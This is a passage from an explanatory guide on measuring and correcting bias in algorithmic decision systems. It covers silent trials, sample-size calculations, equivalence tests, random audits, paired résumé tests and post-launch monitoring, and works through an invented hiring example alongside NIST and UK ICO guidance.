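Many researchers do not measure fairness. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 45 highly cited papers, collected in 2023, on models for heart disease and COVID-19. Some papers compared accuracy between groups, but none reported a fairness measure such as equalized odds.

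### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, an organization runs the model on live cases but hides the output from the people making decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored records but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance, because it labeled every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but the main cause was a change in the image file format. With the format fixed, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

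The researchers then checked the retrained model for bias. It detected every obstructed kidney among the girls, but there were only six. Six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%, although the paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100%.

*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models in hospitals, points out that silent trials can also reveal that developers chose their test cases using information unavailable at the time of the decision. For example, the developers may have left out patients who later moved to another hospital.

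A silent trial shows the gap in flag rates immediately, but measuring error rates requires knowing the outcomes. The Toronto researchers could see which infants had surgery, but a welfare office that hides the model's flags from its investigators may never learn which flagged claims were faulty. It would have to review a sample of those claims.

### How many people does a test need?

To detect a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, a test needs roughly this many people in each group:

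n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The number 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 people. They must all be people without the outcome, such as claimants with sound claims.

False negative rates are calculated only from people who have the outcome, and they are often rare. If they make up 7% of each group, finding 680 in each requires nearly 10,000 people per group (680 / 0.07). *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions. At that pace, the hospital would need more than nine years to admit 10,000 girls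 and 10,000 boys.

Differences in error rates are even harder to detect between small and intersecting groups. Suppose an office has 1,600 sound claims, half from women and half from men. It can reliably detect the difference between a false positive rate of 10% for one sex and 15% for the other. If it divides the claims evenly by sex, five ethnic groups and two age bands, it has 20 groups of 80 claims. If one of these groups has a false positive rate of 10%, another group's rate must be at least 27% for the office to reliably detect that it is higher.

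In very small groups, even the most extreme result is not statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the group sizes and rejection rates for which this is true. For example, if a model rejects 90% of applicants overall, rejecting all 28 members of a group is not significant evidence of a disadvantage at the 5% level, because the probability of this happening by chance is 0.9²⁸, or about 5.2%.

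Testing many groups also produces false alarms. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Roy and colleagues adjust for this with a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports.

### Why a non-significant gap is not proof of fairness

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so an unfair model can pass. The test can also flag a gap too small to matter if the sample is very large.

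*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses equivalence testing instead. The organization states a margin, such as 5 points, and the test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, that means the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin. These invented results show the difference:

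| Sound claims per group | False positive rates | 90% interval for the gap | Ordinary test | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% and 13% | −2.2 to 8.2 points | No significant gap | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 10% and 13% | 1.3 to 4.7 | Significant gap | Pass |
| 2,000 | 10% and 18% | 6.2 to 9.8 | Significant gap | Fail |

If both groups really have a false positive rate of 10%, the office needs about 620 sound claims per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. A 2-point margin raises this to about 3,850. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, the office needs about 1,340 per group for the same chance of passing with the 5-point margin.

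Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, used a margin of 5 points to test their own company's product, which recommends that a health insurer either approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. They compared the product's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real cases. The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference was −1.74 to 0.65 points, well within the margin.

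Only 920 cases included the patient's race. The interval for the racial gap, −4.82 to 3.68 points, was within the 5-point margin, but it extended beyond that margin when the researchers adjusted for differences between medical guidelines. They called the result inconclusive, although an ordinary test had found no significant gap.

Even the clear pass does not rule out bias. The measure combines wrong approvals with unnecessary reviews, so it could show no gap even if one group got more wrong approvals and the other got more unnecessary reviews. The test also treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the nurses and the model share.

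*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that reverses the burden of proof by assuming the gap is within the margin unless the data show otherwise. This suits a regulator that needs firm evidence before imposing a penalty. Passing the test gives an organization little reason to trust its own correction, because even a correction tested on a tiny sample would usually pass.

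### Launching with a comparison group

Only a live test shows how staff respond to a corrected model. The organization can randomly assign cases to the corrected or the old process, a comparison that Amsterdam lacked. If staff cannot run both at once, the organization can introduce the correction one office at a time, in random order.

The test has to compare the gap with the correction to the gap without it. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) gives a simple way to do this for demographic parity: divide the difference between the two gaps by its standard error. The same approach works for error rates but requires a lot of data. Suppose the old process has false positive rates of 10% for men and 15% for women, and the correction brings both to 10%. Detecting this improvement takes about 1,250 sound claims in each of four groups (women and men, with and without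 the correction), or 5,000 in total. Detecting the original gap takes fewer than 1,400 in total. Launching the correction by office usually requires even more claims, because those from the same office tend to be alike.

If randomization is impossible, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing people just above the model's threshold with people just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, except that staff see a recommendation for only one. The comparison estimates the effect of the recommendation, but only for people near the threshold.

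A trial also has to record which demographic groups its participants belong to. In *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* (2022), Olsen reported on a review of 41 randomized trials of medical machine learning, only 11 of which had collected data on race and ethnicity.

### Random checks of people the system did not select

When an organization knows outcomes only for the people it selected, it can check a random sample of the others to estimate how many cases it missed. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to screen 10,000 claims from each of two groups. In each group, the model flags 1,000 claims and 600 of them turn out to be faulty, so the office's records show no difference between the groups. The office then checks 500 random unflagged claims per group and finds 10 faulty ones in group A and 25 in group B. Across all 9,000 unflagged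 claims in each group, that suggests 180 missed cases in A and 450 in B. The model therefore catches about 77% of faulty claims in group A (600 of 780) but only 57% in group B (600 of 1,050).

The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of taxpayers in addition to those it suspects. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used about 72,000 of these random audits, which avoid selection bias, to train and test its models. But random audits miss some tax evasion by people with high incomes, so they do not guarantee correct outcomes.

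A modest number of random checks can help. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), making 10% of simulated tax audits random reduced the bias in estimates for the whole population by a factor of more than 2.5. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions also uses random checks to evaluate a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25 as a random control sample.

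Random checks burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. A welfare office can reduce this burden by having an employee read the file before anyone contacts the claimant. A lender can limit the size of the loans it makes as random checks.

### Paired applications

An employer can test its own system for direct discrimination by running an audit study with two versions of each application. Pairing makes small effects easier to detect because both versions have the same qualifications. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 pairs, each with a man's version and a woman's version. In 30 pairs only the man's version passes, and in 12 only the woman's does. If the model treated both alike, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the employer instead compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women, and around 20% of each group passed, the same gap of 1.8 points could easily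 be due to chance.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automate this kind of test in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They argue that handmade résumés are too expensive for testing systems that companies retrain often. Instead, language models write the résumés and add one demographic signal at a time. The set includes unqualified candidates, to test whether a signal can wrongly promote someone. They recommend using different models to write and score the résumés, because a model may favor its own style.

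A test of the method used 100 invented candidates, five jobs and nine demographic variants. Scores and shortlists stayed within their limits for every variant. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal. An employer should therefore include neutral résumés in its test before treating an alert as evidence of bias.

Comparing paired applications does not detect every unfair gap. If a model penalizes career breaks, and women have more of them, two versions of an application with the same work history will still get the same score.

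### Monitoring after launch

Repeating an ordinary test every month produces too many false alarms. A fair model tested monthly at the 5% level has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Judging each month separately can also miss a small, persistent gap.

Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead. Narla uses a limit of 10 points for the demographic parity gap and allows 1 more point for noise. The monitor adds each month's excess over 11 points to a running total, subtracts any shortfall, and in the standard version never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 10. Here is an invented run:

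| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 8 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The alarm comes in month 7. A rule that triggered only on a single-month gap above 20 points would have missed the problem.

Narla tested this monitor on 21 corrected models with simulated drift. It flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below the limit. It flagged five more after their gaps began to grow again, and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven reached a gap of about 13 points, but too briefly to trigger the monitor.

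Monitoring settings have to suit the number of cases. If an organization monitors false positive rates with only 20 sound claims per group each month, the measured gap will exceed 11 points in nearly one month out of five, even when both groups have a true rate of 10%. Roy and colleagues found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the particular sample of simulated patients than on the disease, and an alarm level tuned on one sample did not work reliably on another. An organization can repeatedly simulate a fair model with its own monthly case numbers and choose an alarm level that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also needs to watch for gaps in both directions, because a correction can overshoot.

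### Which results should count as failure?

If an organization chooses its limits after seeing the results, it can excuse almost any gap. In its fairness assessment, for example, DWP weighs its statistics alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards and any payment delays. These factors all matter, but an organization can decide before seeing the results how large a gap they could justify.

The welfare office could write down before launch that its correction fails if any of these things happens:

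- The 90% interval for the gap in false positive rates lies entirely beyond 5 points, in either direction.
- Any group's false positive rate is more than 2 points higher than under the old process.
- The model catches a smaller share of faulty claims than caseworkers do.
- Investigations increase by more than 10%.
- Staff overrule the model so unevenly that the gap in final decisions exceeds 5 points.

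These numbers are only examples, and the right measure depends on the harm. Roy and colleagues argue that for an alert about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the gap in missed cases matters most because delayed treatment can kill.

The plan also has to cover inconclusive results. The office could extend the trial once and withdraw the correction if the interval still crosses the limit. Without such a rule, a system could run for years and never pass. After a failure, the office should compare the old process with the corrected one on the same measures before reverting.

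### What access do outside auditors need?

An auditor who can only submit test cases can run paired applications but cannot measure error rates among real people. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for auditors who can make only a limited number of queries. An auditor who receives only totals, like Meta's reviewer, can check the arithmetic but not the records used to calculate the totals.

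A full audit requires individual records with each person's group, score, decision and eventual outcome. The auditor also needs the thresholds, the results of the old process, and a log of every change to the model. The log matters because an update can make an earlier audit obsolete. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) calculates how many cases an auditor needs if the owner may keep changing the model. The required number of cases rises slowly with the number of models the owner could switch to, but halving the margin of error quadruples it.

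Outside scrutiny can fall far short of this, as access to DWP's model shows. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had to use freedom of information rules to get an 11-page internal analysis. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

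IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, got more access when it visited the department and saw restricted data. It concluded that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, but it could not publish the details. A model that leaves out nationality could still produce a gap between nationalities.

Privacy law, including the EU's new rule on sensitive data, can make this kind of access difficult. An outside auditor may have to rely on the organization's staff to run the tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

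### Is this standard too expensive for small organizations?

An employer that hires ten people a year will not have enough outcomes to measure a 5-point gap. Even large organizations may struggle to afford a randomized trial. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, notes that these trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier step.

A vendor can pay for the benchmark tests, the tests at other sites and a randomized trial, and share the results with every customer, so a small organization does not have to run every test itself. The organization can then run a short silent trial to look for broken data feeds, and use paired applications to check for direct discrimination. Neither check requires thousands of recorded outcomes.

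Customers can also pool their data. Suppose 50 offices use the same model, and each has 200 sound claims per group a year. If both groups have a false positive rate of 10%, one office alone has an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of about 9 points. Together, the offices could rule out an average gap of about 1.2 points. But even if the average gap is small, one office could have a large gap, especially if its claimants differ from those at other offices, and it would not have enough data of its own to find out.

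## How should practitioners use these methods in the meantime?

Until stronger evidence exists, a team should test a correction on its own cases and keep it only if the corrected model does better than both the uncorrected model and the existing process, without harming other groups. The steps below follow an invented delivery company that receives 12,000 applications a year for customer-service jobs. Its recruiters read every résumé and invite 30% of applicants to a phone interview. The company wants a language model, accessed through a vendor, to take over this first screening.

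### Name the harm and the people who bear it

The main harm is that a qualified applicant gets no interview. The company therefore compares the percentage of qualified women the model selects with the percentage of qualified men. Before seeing any results, it limits the gap to 5 percentage points. It also decides that the selection rate for any group of qualified applicants may not fall more than 5 points below that group's rate under the recruiters.

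The team then asks how much the model would help. Recruiters spend about four minutes on each résumé, so the model could save 800 hours a year. If that doesn't justify the risk to applicants, the team can stop here.

To measure any gap, the company needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that guesses based on names are too inaccurate for monitoring bias, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026). So the company asks applicants for their sex, age, ethnicity and any disability on a voluntary form that recruiters cannot see. To keep the numbers simple, suppose everyone answers.

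### Check what the model predicts

The company's first prompt contains the résumés of 50 successful employees, 41 of them men, and asks the model to find similar applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a comparable mistake that Amazon made between 2014 and 2017. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on ten years of its own hiring data, and the tool learned to associate the word "women's" and the names of two all-women's colleges with rejection. Removing the gendered terms did not help because the model used other proxies, and Amazon abandoned the project.

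The delivery company replaces the 50 résumés with five written job requirements. Two recruiters also grade past applications against these requirements without seeing names, so the team knows which applicants were qualified. The grades are imperfect, since someone who looks qualified on paper may still do the job badly.

### Measure the initial gap and look for its cause

The team runs the model on 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, to select 600. The recruiters have graded 400 of the men and 400 of the women as qualified. The model selects 248 of the qualified men (62%) and 216 of the qualified women (54%). The gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 13.7, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

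Teams that react to every measured fairness gap will often correct models that don't need correcting. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) compared rules for deciding when to act. Acting on the measured gap alone gave false alarms in 37% of the cases where action was not justified. A rule that combined several kinds of evidence reduced this to 4% and missed 5% of the cases that needed action.

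Next, the team swaps the names on the résumés, which hardly changes the results. An instruction to ignore sex would therefore probably do little, even if such instructions were reliable. The cause is career breaks. The model selects only 30% of qualified applicants who have taken more than a year off, compared with 63% of the others. Among the qualified applicants, 100 women and 20 men have taken such a break. None of the five requirements involves unbroken employment, so the team removes the dates from each résumé and gives the model the applicant's total years of experience instead.

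### Compare the correction with the alternatives

The team tests the correction on 2,000 later applications, which again include 400 qualified people of each sex. The recruiters had selected 600 of these applicants, so each version of the model also selects 600.

| Who selects | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 232 (58%) | 212 (53%) | 5 points |
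| Uncorrected model | 244 (61%) | 216 (54%) | 7 points |
| Corrected model | 240 (60%) | 236 (59%) | 1 point |

The corrected model has the smallest gap and finds the most qualified people. But the 90% interval for its gap is −4.7 to 6.7 points, so the team can't yet rule out a gap above its limit.

The team can be more confident that the correction helped, because both versions of the model scored the same people. Among the qualified women, 28 gained an interview and 8 lost one. Among the qualified men, 10 gained one and 14 lost one. The gap therefore shrank by 6 points, with a 90% interval of 2.8 to 9.2.

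### Check the groups that the correction did not target

The team now compares results by age, ethnicity and disability. Of the 800 qualified applicants, 120 are over 50. The recruiters selected 66 of them (55%) and the uncorrected model selected 65 (54%), but the corrected model selects only 50 (42%). Now that its inputs include total years of experience, the model appears to treat people with long careers as overqualified.

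The team should stop at this point. Qualified applicants over 50 do 13 points worse than they did under the recruiters, well beyond the 5-point limit. Launching the model because it treats women and men more equally would repeat the oversight of Amsterdam, which never checked how its model treated parents.

The team may revise the correction once, for example by telling the model only whether an applicant has the required two years of experience. It has to test the new version on a third set of applications, because repeatedly adjusting a model on the same data will eventually produce a good result by luck. If the second version also fails, the company keeps its recruiters.

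### Launch in stages and write down when to reverse

Suppose the second version passes. The company then launches it in three stages:

1. **One month in silence.** The model scores 1,000 live applications while recruiters decide as usual. The team looks for refusals and missing scores.
2. **Three months on half of the applications.** The company assigns 3,000 applications at random to the model or the recruiters.
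3. **Full use with a check.** Recruiters still screen a random 10% of applications, and they grade a sample of those that the model rejected.

Recruiters should make the final hiring decisions, because none of the 40 works coded in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* established that AI can safely make final employment decisions on its own.

The company returns to its recruiters if any of these things happens:

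- The 90% interval for the gap between women and men lies entirely beyond 5 points, in either direction.
- Another group clearly does more than 5 points worse than under the recruiters.
- The model fails to score more than 1% of résumés.
- The vendor replaces the model. The company then starts again with the silent stage.
- After a year of full use, the data still cannot rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

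A team shouldn't copy its alarm thresholds from another employer. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and it recommends using a labeled sample to set the threshold for each deployment.

The three-month trial can catch only serious failures. It gives the model about 300 qualified applicants of each sex, so the measured gap could be off by almost 7 points either way. To have a good chance of confirming that the gap is below 5 points, the company needs about 1,650 of each, which is eight months of all its applications.

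Testing is also expensive. Two recruiters have each graded three sets of 2,000 résumés, which takes 800 hours in total at four minutes per résumé. The company has spent a full year's savings before the launch, and it may have to repeat some of the work when the vendor changes the model. Screening résumés by hand will often cost smaller employers less.

### Is an imperfect correction better than none?

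Many people would find this procedure too cautious. In an article carried by the Pulitzer Center, Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam had tried to correct bias in its welfare model but had not systematically tried to correct it in its caseworkers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the wider argument that AI, though biased, is less biased than people, who rely on mental shortcuts and make inconsistent decisions.

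This is a good reason to test the old process as strictly as the new one, but it doesn't show which will do better. In the invented case, the corrected model treated women and men more equally than the recruiters did but treated older applicants much worse. A biased model can also do more damage than a biased recruiter, because it affects all 12,000 résumés rather than only those one person reads.

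Chen also believes that progress requires trial and error, and that "you have to pay that cost". In a welfare system, applicants bear much of the burden, as they may wait longer for their money or face a home visit. A silent trial lets a team find many of its mistakes before they affect anyone.

A compromise is to let the model decide only the clear cases. If recruiters read the 20% of résumés the model is least certain about, the company still saves 640 of the 800 hours. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this approach an underdeveloped line of research. The team would have to check which applicants fall into the uncertain group, since the recruiters have biases too.

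### Should the target and the data come first?

Others argue that a team should repair the target and the data before adjusting a model. The Amazon case and the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness both support this view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the right remedy depends on where the distortion enters the process. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended looking beyond data and software to the social factors that shape how people develop technology.

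The evidence for checking the target first is strong. A correction can balance a model's errors even when the model is predicting the wrong outcome, and a method that repairs one fault in the data can make another worse. Checking also takes little effort. For example, the delivery company only had to read its own prompt.

Waiting for perfect data is harder to justify. Employers don't know how well the people they rejected would have done the job, and they keep using the old process while they wait. Fixing the target may not be enough, either. The delivery company still had an 8-point gap after it replaced the 50 résumés with job requirements. A team that knows its target is wrong should fix it first. If the target is reasonable but the data is imperfect, the team can try a limited correction, as long as it compares the results with those of the old process.

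### When should nobody deploy the system?

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the welfare model itself, however the city corrected it. Fairness measures cannot settle the council's argument about proportionality. Suppose 3% of applications are fraudulent, the figure the council cited, and that in every group a model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants. Out of 1,000 applications, it flags 24 fraudulent ones and 97 honest ones. The model satisfies equalized odds, yet about four out of five people it flags have committed no fraud. These numbers overstate the problem in Amsterdam, because its model also screened for other errors, which are more common than fraud. But they show that a model can burden groups equally and still not be worth using.

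Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government may use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. He added that even a correction for migrant women, the group he had warned about, could leave those in certain postcodes worse off. Loek Berkers, who worked on the model, replied that many of these concerns apply to caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and the distrust that welfare recipients face.

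The case against deployment is strongest when a wrong decision does serious harm, people cannot avoid the system and the expected benefit is small. It is weaker for systems that offer help. De Zwart himself suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by that algorithm might do little more than send someone an unnecessary letter.

A decision not to deploy leaves the old process in place, so it should come with a plan to test and improve that process. The decision should also come early. Amsterdam officials had been working on the project for years before Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of it in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

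### How does official guidance compare?

NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a playbook of suggested actions. Much of the playbook matches the procedure above. NIST's *Measure* advises teams to identify the harms and the groups affected, including overlapping groups, and to decide in advance what gap is acceptable and what they will do if it grows. It also suggests comparing the system with simpler models and with human performance. NIST's *Manage* recommends deciding whether development should go ahead at all, considering alternatives without AI, and setting thresholds for shutting a system down.

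The playbook goes beyond the evidence when it tells teams to apply pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. It doesn't explain when each is likely to help, and it recommends all three equally even though it cites the study by Lamba and colleagues, in which group-specific thresholds worked far more reliably than resampling. Its list of fairness actions doesn't include comparing the corrected system with the uncorrected one, although the playbook warns elsewhere that AI systems "do not transfer well outside of the training environment".

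NIST also advises updating models regularly to keep gaps within acceptable limits. This advice is sound only if the team checks every group after each update, because some updates widened the gaps in the study of US veterans' hospitals.

US guidance is changing. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the document. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment. The Education Department has withdrawn its guidance on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

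British guidance is more specific about hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers should monitor bias more widely.

The ICO expects monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*. A monthly review can reveal a broken system, but most employers have too few applicants to measure a small gap each month. The delivery company sees about 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men a month. Even if every qualified applicant had the same 60% chance of selection, the measured gap between women and men would exceed 5 percentage points in about three months out of ten, so the company should also combine its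 results over time.

According to Inside Global Tech's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* (2024), the ICO said that a tool's accuracy should generally exceed "better than random" thresholds. Employers should also compare the tool with their own recruiters, because a tool can do much better than random and still choose worse candidates than the people it replaces.

British authorities also differ in emphasis over who should prevent the harm. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* holds organizations responsible for the tools they use, even if someone else built them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to organizations that are often less able to spot or prevent harm. Until the law changes, an employer can follow the ICO's suggestion and ask the vendor which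 groups its training data covered, what bias it has found and what fairness tests it has run. The delivery company should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the company has time to repeat its own tests.
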